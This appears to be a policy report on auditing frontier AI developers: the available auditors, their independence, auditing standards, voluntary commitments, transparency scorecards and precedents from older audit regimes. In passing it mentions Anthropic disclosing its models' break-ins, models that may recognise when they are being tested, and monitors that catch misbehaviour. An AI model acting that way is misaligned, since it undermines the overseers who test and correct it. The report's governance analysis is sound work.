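Stan reports that the companies that signed the White House accord must hire their auditors by the end of December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. An auditor who starts promptly could therefore spend a month without finished standards to audit against, and those standards will be the company's own. The Illinois and EU laws also let companies decide much of what they are audited against.

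### The available auditors

Specialist evaluators know the most about frontier models, but they are small organisations. METR and Apollo have each sent six people to work inside a company. METR, a nonprofit, told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. Its staff design tests of what models can do on their own and measure how well automated monitors catch misbehaviour. This prepares them well to judge the quality of a company's tests, but less well to check approval records to see whether managers followed the rules.

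Accounting firms have the opposite strengths. The four largest networks (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) together employ well over a million people and routinely check companies against written controls. EY and others already carry out DSA audits. But the firms would need to hire or borrow people who can tell a strong test of biological risk from a weak one.

Consulting firms have the money to buy that expertise. Accenture's planned investment in evaluating AI comes to at least $200 million a year, about 13 times what METR was seeking. But Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt its sales. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group for this adoption work in December 2025.

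Security companies already do parts of the job. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, and Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, certifies companies' security and AI management. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary.

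Government institutes don't need fees from the companies and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. But the institutes mostly test models and don't give formal opinions on whether a company met a standard. They also depend on the government of the day. For example, the White House reportedly supervises the American testing centre.

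The market for checking ordinary AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, is much larger. The British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024, of which 84 specialised in it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) nevertheless describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) shows that the UK was still exploring ways to support a high-quality market.

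### Does Illinois require a profession that doesn't exist?

In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski point out that the Illinois act creates no licence for auditors and no board that could discipline a bad one. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if AI auditing became a profession. The trade association NetChoice (2026), whose members have included Google and Meta, went further in testimony against the bill, saying that companies could not comply because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models.

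NetChoice is right that nobody had written auditing standards for this subject. But American accountants have general standards for examining whether a company has complied with almost any set of requirements clear enough to check. The Illinois audit largely takes this form, because the main question is whether a company followed its own safety framework. An accountant could check a specific promise against the company's records, but no auditing standard will help much if the framework commits the company only to taking "appropriate steps".

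The Malackowskis also argue that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with AI companies, and that the act forbids these. That overstates the ban, which covers financial interests, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. A research relationship isn't necessarily financial. It is less clear how the act would treat the free use of models that companies give METR and other evaluators.

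A rough calculation suggests there are enough people for the first audits. Five companies very probably meet the Illinois thresholds. If each audit took ten people six months (an assumption), the five audits would take 25 person-years of work a year. METR and Apollo could not supply that alone, especially while they also work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. An accounting firm could if it provided most of the staff and brought in a few specialists for the technical questions. Desai also thinks the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

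*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the industry's objection weak because the audit duty starts only in 2028, which leaves time to develop methods. It also reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, which was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, so at least two of the companies that will need an auditor seem to expect that one will be available.

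The history of financial auditing gives some support to both sides. The Malackowskis describe a fixed sequence in which people learn to measure a new technology and then a profession forms around the measurement. One of their examples is Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. Financial auditing followed this sequence less closely. In 1933 and 1934 Congress made audits compulsory for companies that sold securities to the public, but it did not create the board that inspects audit firms until 2002, after Enron collapsed. Illinois can therefore probably get its audits before the profession has fully formed, but it will have no easy way to tell a good auditor from a poor one.

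### Who picks, pays and dismisses the auditor

In nearly every current or planned arrangement, including the DSA, the Illinois act and the White House accord, the company picks its auditor. Desai describes how a company could abuse this choice by hiring a firm that had helped design the safety controls, then agreeing on a scope that leaves out the main risks. The audit report could be accurate and favourable, but customers might mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system.

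Payment is the most obvious source of pressure on assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. METR avoids this by taking no money from frontier developers, but it still needs their permission to see confidential information, and they can withdraw that permission without giving a reason. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be unfortunate but would not threaten its existence. The loss would be a much greater threat to an organisation built around inside access. METR has acknowledged that wanting to stay on good terms with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report.

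Curi also reports complaints that people at METR are too close to the companies they would police, and to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded research on AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to join METR, and METR's progress report mentions an economist who came from OpenAI. METR answered that it doesn't take funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

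That answer is reasonable for the Hugging Face report, but it doesn't cover METR's later work inside OpenAI. An American accountant cannot work on the audit of a listed company if their spouse sits on its board. By that standard, the investigator would have to stay out of METR's current assessment at OpenAI.

The two complaints also point to opposite errors. Someone who shares the movement's fears might exaggerate a risk, while someone with friends at OpenAI might play it down. In its published work, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but still concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, which is some evidence against both complaints. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right, so banning auditors from hiring former employees would do more harm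 than barring those employees from auditing their old company for a year or two.

### Remedies for dependence

Legislators and researchers have used or proposed at least five ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

| Remedy | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The Federation of American Scientists proposes an opt-in fee paid by AI companies | Companies can stop paying unless the fee is compulsory |
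| Assignment by a public body | In the same proposal, a federal clearinghouse matches auditors with audits | Politicians may influence the body |
| Rotation | A DSA auditor may serve the same company for at most ten years in a row | There are few replacements, and each has to learn the company's systems |
| Ban on other business | A DSA auditor may not sell the company related services for 12 months before and after the audit | It excludes some of the people who know the systems best |
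| Liability | Investors can sue accountants over misleading audit opinions | Small nonprofits could not pay large damages |

The Federation of American Scientists combines the first two remedies. Its clearinghouse would also accredit auditors and oversee their firms. Of these remedies, assignment most directly limits a company's power to shop for a friendly auditor. The federation wants private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could be exposed to the same influence, and an administration that wanted lenient audits could accredit and assign lenient auditors.

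Rotation and bans on other business work best when there are many auditors to choose from. If only four organisations can examine a frontier model properly, a strict ban might exclude three of them because they had tested models for the same company within the past year. American rules for listed companies offer a compromise on rotation by requiring the lead audit partner to change every five years but allowing the firm to stay.

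Making auditors liable would favour the largest firms. METR could not cover even a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, and an insurer might refuse to insure it. Accounting firms could afford more, but they might fear lawsuits and write opinions so cautious that readers would learn little. Losing a licence, the penalty for IVOs in the FRONTIER Act, would threaten large and small auditors more evenly.

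None of the five remedies deals directly with the dismissal of auditors, but financial auditing has a simple solution. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would have stopped companies from quietly leaving METR's spring pilot, and it would work even with only a handful of auditors.

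### What the available standards check

The best-known American framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It groups AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", for example, a company should choose suitable tests for the risks it has identified and document the results. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers 12 risks, including false statements made with confidence. The framework is voluntary. It has no pass mark, so an auditor could use it as a list of questions for Google but could not conclude from it that Gemini was safe enough.

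An organisation can get a certificate for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. It chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Outside auditors then read documents, interview staff and check samples of records.

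Because a certificate's value depends on the body that issues it, national accreditation bodies check the certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. The standard covers requirements including how much auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. This is the kind of oversight that the Malackowskis find missing in Illinois, but it applies to audits of management systems, not to safety tests of frontier models.

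Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited to issue it. Such certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic's should therefore still have been in force when Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave many incomplete or wrong answers in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting test in June 2026, and when Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in July.

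These failures don't mean that Schellman made a mistake. The standard requires Anthropic to have a process for finding and treating risks, but sets no minimum share of correct answers about polling places. If Anthropic had identified wrong election answers as a risk, assigned someone to deal with it and kept records, it could meet the requirement even if Claude still left out deadlines. After the break-ins, an auditor would check whether Anthropic had investigated the cause and changed its procedures, not whether the next model would behave safely. One advantage of this approach is that the certificate stays meaningful when Anthropic replaces a model, because the management system changes much more slowly than Claude.

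Two newer standards, to which METR staff contributed according to METR's progress report, deal with evaluations themselves. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. STREAM lists what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations were rigorous, and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. Both standards would help readers judge how much to trust a test, but they don't define what result is acceptable.

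MLCommons' AILuminate comes closer to a standard for behaviour. It grades chatbots and models by the share of unsafe answers they give across 12 hazard categories. For the top grade, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers can be unsafe. By the rule of three, an evaluator could support that claim with about 3,000 independent test conversations that produced no unsafe answers, though only for conversations like those in the test. AILuminate doesn't cover how a company approves releases or secures a model's weights, so an auditor would have to combine it with something like ISO/IEC 42001.

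At the Commission's request, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing European standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems. They missed their original deadline of April 2025, and a draft on quality management went out for public comment that October. Once the Commission formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. These standards will matter little for general chatbots, which normally aren't high-risk systems.

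China already sets numerical pass marks for chatbots. Western regulators could use the same method without the political content of China's standards. They would have to decide how often a chatbot may fail a suicidal user, though, and companies and legislators have little reason to propose a number.

### An industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may try to write standards together. They were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the body would test advanced models before release. CNN traced the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to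 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a private organisation that its members fund, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine them or expel them, which would end most of their business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. An AI body on this model could hire engineers at industry salaries and update its tests far faster than a legislature could. But if membership were voluntary, a company that expected to fail the tests could stay out.

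The companies already have a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum (2025) has described how its members use third-party assessments, which it presents as a complement to internal testing "where appropriate". That leaves the developer to decide whether to use one, as with most invited assessments so far.

Elon Musk has suggested another form of self-regulation, in which leading American and Chinese companies would test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skills and a strong incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them and learn from the models. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to give xAI a version of ChatGPT with its safeguards off.

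Henry Papadatos, who directs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that relying on the companies' goodwill was not sufficient. Rubio-Licht similarly argues that a company that fails a test should have to fix the model or hold it back. The Trump administration seems unlikely to impose such a requirement soon. A White House official told Curi that the companies understood the technology best and should agree among themselves on what they want.

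Rubio-Licht also reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which is some evidence that at least one company doesn't see self-regulation purely as a way to avoid the law. An industry body could help such a law by drafting technical standards for IVOs to use. It would need a supervisor able to reject weak standards, because companies that write their own are likely to leave out the tests they would fail.

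### What has to happen after a bad result

Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and previously worked on responsible AI at Meta. She argues that outside testing will not make frontier models safe by itself, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports. She told Rubio-Licht that effective assessment also needs:

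- standards for measurement;
- channels for telling the right outsiders when a model fails a safety check;
- an obligation to fix what the assessors find;
- a clear division of responsibilities, so that the exercise doesn't become a box to tick.

The FRONTIER Act would come closest of the American schemes to meeting these conditions, because officials could stop a release after a bad finding. Under the White House accord, a company would not have to disclose such a finding to anyone outside it.

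The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which Bogen co-wrote, adds that badly designed rules could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits.

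The Illinois thresholds for computing power and revenue make this kind of escape harder, although a company could still promise less in its framework.

### What internal auditors could add

An outside auditor who visits once a year will miss a lot, because companies update their models so often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies also employ internal auditors, who would report to the board and not to the managers they check. Large companies and banks have long had internal audit departments. The EU's code of practice also calls for signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but it doesn't specify who should provide it.

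Gomez and colleagues compare three things internal auditors could examine. Checks of a model, such as testing whether its filters withstand attack, give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. Checks of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, cost less and stay valid longer. Checks of governance, such as who can overrule a decision to delay a release, are the cheapest and stay valid the longest. A company could therefore review its governance once a year and its models much more often.

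They favour a mixed team, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The executive could give each specialist only the information needed for their task. This might ease the dispute over trade secrets, since an employee could check the most sensitive training data while outsiders examined the rest.

Internal auditors could have caught some of the problems described earlier. They might have noticed that Anthropic's survey summary counted a missing answer as a "no", or tested whether ChatGPT's alerts reached parents with new accounts. But outsiders would not normally see the results, and the auditors' careers would still depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an in-house team raises more concerns about independence than an outside provider does.

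The White House signatories have promised to form internal teams to monitor model safety by December, the same deadline as for their external auditors. If those teams keep good records, the external auditors can spend less time reconstructing what happened and more time rerunning a sample of the checks.

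## Audits promised compared with audits performed

The White House signatories must hire auditors by the end of December under the latest in a series of collective promises that began in July 2023. The record of the earlier promises gives some idea of how much to expect from this one.

### What to count

A count of papers, bills or headlines would make auditing look more advanced than it is. Papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* propose audits but don't carry any out. Legislators in California and New York included requirements for outside audits in at least three AI bills, but none of those requirements became law. News outlets also report the same promise repeatedly, for example when companies sign an accord and again when they agree on a date for it.

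Counting only full audits, by contrast, leaves out narrower outside reviews, such as SecureBio's tests for OpenAI and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. By the strict definition of Brundage and colleagues, there had been no full audits by the end of 2025. That count doesn't distinguish OpenAI and Anthropic from companies that allow no outside review. Yet the reviews by SecureBio and METR gave outsiders information they don't get from those companies.

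### The promises since 2023

| Date | Promise | What it says about outside testing | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Companies will do internal and external red teaming | Seven companies at first, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft; eight more in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | Developers should combine internal testing with independent external testing | Governments issued it; companies can choose to report on their compliance |
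| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul | Companies will consider outside evaluations as appropriate, and explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Independent evaluators must test models that pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others; xAI for the safety chapter only |
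| September 2026 | White House accord | An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess safeguards | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX |

The 2026 accord is worded more strongly than the 2023 promise, which a company could keep by paying a contractor to attack its model for a few days. The accord calls for an independent party to assess whether the safeguards work. But fewer companies signed it, and Microsoft and Amazon did not, though both had joined the 2023 promise.

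Researchers have followed up the 2023 commitments more thoroughly than any others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The 16 companies met 53% of the indicators on average, with scores ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered every type of risk named in the commitments. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

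These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company may have kept a promise without disclosing it. The commitments were also vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. Nobody could settle the doubtful cases, because the White House had not set up a way to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them.

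The Seoul commitments also required each company to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) partly checks whether they did, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks. The institute found none from the French developer Mistral or the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had also signed in Seoul. A framework is only a plan, though, and the institute's reviewers found no internal or external audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's.

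The other promises provide less evidence so far. Companies write their own reports under the G7 code, and the White House accord and enforcement of the EU's rules are too recent to judge.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law the day before that story appeared.

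### How outsiders score the companies

Two regular scorecards cover many of the same companies, and the older one measures transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time.

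The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Companies changed less than this fall suggests, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and kept only nine of the previous 100 unchanged.

Only five of the 13 companies in the index named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks: OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM and AI21 Labs. Only IBM published a risk evaluation with the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat it. The index assessed the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so these results are now rather old.

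Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 indicators each after seeing their first results, which raised their final scores by almost 10 points on average. This suggests that a scorer who works only from public documents will miss quite a lot. Seven companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined to take part. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

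The Future of Life Institute's index grades safety practices more broadly. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

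One indicator in the index covers whether a company commissions independent experts to check its own safety evaluations, which is close to the definition of an audit. All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned". That is slightly harsh on Anthropic, because METR had already reviewed two of its risk arguments. However, those reviews concerned models earlier than Claude Opus 4.7, which the index assessed.

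The index has more to report on tests before release. Four companies named outside testers, and the table shows the terms they disclosed.

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute | Five organisations, including Apollo and SecureBio | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Eight organisations, including Apollo and Deloitte |
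| Deepest access | Early version, with its full chain of thought | Version without safety training or filters | Version with safety filters off | Version without safety training or filters |
| Longest continuous access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Payment | Not stated | Offered to all; some decline | Yes | Not stated |
| Publication | Testers may publish after company review | Pre-release results need OpenAI's approval | Google summarises the results and has the final say | Not stated |

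Google and Meta hadn't named their contracted evaluators in the 2025 transparency index, so naming them now is probably progress. The reviewers think payment by the developer limits evaluators' independence, while Google and OpenAI say payment never depends on the results. Timing is another weakness. OpenAI reported that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely, whereas Meta said its outside tests came before such use.

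The grades warrant some caution. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a call the institute organised to prohibit superintelligence. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

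### The record against the five conditions

| Condition for standard practice | Record as of early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors cover most major chatbots, including those of unwilling companies | Assessors have had non-public access at the makers of four major chatbots, and each company could have refused | Not met |
| Audits recur on a schedule | Most tests follow product launches or incidents; ChatGPT's first yearly audit under EU law is still to come | Not met |
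| Auditors apply shared criteria | Assessors mostly use their own tests or the company's own framework | Not met |
| The auditor is independent and has enough access | Some assessors refuse company money and see internal records, but companies choose them and limit what they see | Partly met at a few companies |
| Results are public and bad ones have consequences | Many assessors publish, often after redactions; companies decide whether to act on the findings | Publication partly met; consequences not met |

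The yearly EU audits of X and Bing come closest to meeting the condition that audits follow a schedule, but it isn't clear that the auditors seriously tested Grok or Copilot. Most of the progress since 2023 has been in giving outsiders access, mostly at companies that were already willing to allow it.

### Why practice lags behind the promises

The gap between audits promised and audits performed has at least five plausible explanations: companies are reluctant, no law requires audits, there are too few auditors, the methods are immature, and new models come out too quickly. These have different remedies, so it matters which is right.

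The large differences in how much companies disclose are evidence of reluctance. Immature methods and fast releases affect every developer, but IBM disclosed nearly everything on the transparency index while xAI disclosed very little. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. These differences are weaker evidence about audits, since a company can publish the size of its training data without letting anyone see its records. IBM also sells mostly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation than ChatGPT's users do.

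A legal duty can get reluctant companies audited, but it doesn't guarantee good audits. The EU's Digital Services Act has led to audits even of services whose owners had little enthusiasm for them, and many of those audits were disappointing. A duty would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of volunteering for a tough audit, which brings costs and risks that rivals avoid. Wan and colleagues found that five large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored in the middle of their index. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

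Assessors have turned away willing companies less often than they have asked for more than a company would give, as Apollo and Transluce did at OpenAI. Meta also found eight outside organisations to help with a single model. This suggests that a shortage of auditors is not the main problem, though it could become serious if several governments required deep audits at once.

Immature methods explain another part of the gap. They are the main reason nobody can give high assurance that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities, especially when it may recognise the test. Outsiders could use existing methods to check whether staff ran the tests that a safety framework promises, but companies rarely allow even that.

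Developers release models so often that findings about a particular model go out of date, sometimes before publication. Frequent releases are a much weaker excuse for not auditing things that change slowly, such as who can stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic audits of governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of the product in between. Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

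Basic audits therefore seem to be missing mostly because of reluctance and the lack of a legal duty, while deeper ones are missing because the methods are immature. Distrust is one reason there is no legal duty. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks and others in the administration see the push for oversight as an attempt by the leading companies to write rules that protect their position. This distrust extends to evaluators with ties to those companies, so better safeguards for auditors' independence might make a law easier to pass and the audits more credible.

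### The case that audits are premature

Some critics would accept all of this and still oppose compulsory audits for now. A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes people trust a chatbot more. Journalists and customers would probably remember that the company passed but forget that the test was short or that a newer model had replaced the one tested. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute has warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than rivals' when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

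Early rules could also make poor methods permanent. Once companies and accounting firms build their procedures around a checklist, they will have reasons to resist a stricter one. Expensive audits could protect the largest developers from smaller competitors.

The cost argument is the weakest of these, at least for the Illinois law. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and for a company just above that line, an AAL-1 audit at the top of the estimated price range would cost about 0.12% of revenue.

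A more serious danger is that audits could give false reassurance, but companies already publish reassuring claims about their own models, and waiting for better methods leaves those claims unchecked. The best response is to start with questions auditors can answer now, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it tested the version it released, and whether its public statements match its records. Auditors would give no overall verdict of "safe", and would state what they couldn't check and when their findings expire. They would also gain practice and learn which methods work, which is hard to do without access to real companies.

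This reply is weaker when an audit brings legal benefits. California's SB 813 lets companies use some audits as evidence in court, so a company could gain from a lenient audit even if the public learns little from it. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring audits now and withholding the legal benefits until there is evidence that the audits catch real failures.

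## How long standardisation may take

A legislature can set the date of the first compulsory audit. It has much less control over when auditors agree on criteria, or when anyone changes a decision because of an audit. Predictions about when chatbots will "get audited" can therefore be years apart without contradicting each other, because they may refer to any of four milestones:

1. The first legally required audit. Somebody publishes an audit report on a standalone chatbot or its maker because a law demands it.
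2. Coverage of most major chatbots. At least five of the nine compared earlier (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), or their makers, have had such an audit.
3. Shared criteria. Auditors of different companies apply the same written standard, and the companies did not each write their own.
4. Trusted results. Regulators, customers or investors rely on the audits, and a bad one usually leads to a fix, a delayed release or a penalty.

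Auditing can be standard practice, by the test used here, only after all four.

### How long other audits took

| | US company accounts | Information security | Digital Services Act | New York City hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Securities Act, 1933 | British standard, 1995 | Adopted October 2022 | Became law December 2021 |
| First audits under the scheme | Almost at once | Late 1990s | Published after 25 months | Enforced after 19 months |
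| Shared criteria | After 6 to 15 years | International standard after 10 years | Common audit rules after 16 months, but companies set their own benchmarks | City rules in 2023 |
| Trusted and acted on | Oversight board after 69 years | Depends on the customer | Not consistently after three rounds | Not by the official review after four years |

Companies quickly complied with the audit requirement in the Securities Act of 1933, because most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already hired auditors. But the profession had no binding rules on what an auditor must check. At McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, managers invented about $19 million in assets. The auditors missed it because they neither inspected the inventory nor wrote to the supposed customers. The fraud emerged in December 1938, and within a year the accountants' professional body called for both checks. It adopted general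 auditing standards in 1948. Accountants then largely supervised themselves until 2002, when Enron's collapse led Congress to create a board to oversee auditors.

AI audits could take more or less time to standardise than financial audits did. Accountants in 1933 already knew how to audit a company, whereas auditors of frontier AI are still working out their methods. But legislators can now copy rules on independence and inspection that took accountants almost 70 years to acquire.

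Customers created most of the demand for information security certification. The British Standards Institution published its standard, BS 7799, in 1995, and an international version, ISO/IEC 27001, followed in 2005. The International Organization for Standardization counted about 5,800 certificates at the end of 2006 and more than 70,000 at the end of 2022. Growth was slow partly because a company had little reason to pay for a certificate until its customers asked for one. People who use a free chatbot won't ask for one, but AI certification may still spread faster because the same certifiers can do the work. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate 13 months after that standard came out.

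The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent because ChatGPT now falls under it. The act dates from 19 October 2022, and the first 19 services published their audits around the end of November 2024. The law's timetable accounted for most of that time, but the Commission also adopted the detailed audit rules only in October 2023 and published them in February 2024, after the first audited period had begun in August 2023. X's first report, *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), left out every duty for which the auditor had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

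Companies have since settled into a yearly cycle, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the third round. The results are harder to use, because nearly every service received a negative opinion, so a negative opinion does little to distinguish one company from another. According to KPMG, 18 of 19 services received one in the first round, and according to Compact (2026), 19 of 23 did in the second.

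Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports evidence that Meta failed to learn from experience, even where the risk stayed largely unchanged across its first four yearly assessments. The timing of ChatGPT's first audit under the DSA therefore seems fairly predictable, but it is much harder to predict when any consequences would follow.

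New York City's hiring law shows that compulsory audits can fail to become standard practice. The city postponed enforcement until July 2023 while it wrote the rules. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must post with job listings. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found only 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months.

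Some employers that haven't published audits may have decided that the law doesn't cover their software. Researchers also suggest, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, that a company's lawyers may consider ignoring the law less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

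In a December 2025 review, New York's state comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State reviewers found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, while the city had found one among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

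Missing audits should be easier to spot in Illinois. Its law probably covers fewer than ten companies, which must register with the state from January 2027, and officials will publish a list of those that do. The fear of lawsuits is more likely to apply in Illinois too. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, warns AI developers that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in court.

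### The calendar to 2029

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | White House signatories hire auditors (voluntary); ChatGPT's first audited period under the DSA begins |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois and New York laws take effect |
| Early 2027 | Virginia legislators may consider licences for auditors |
| 31 December 2027 | Latest date to complete ChatGPT's first DSA audit |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audit duty begins; California's criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) are due |
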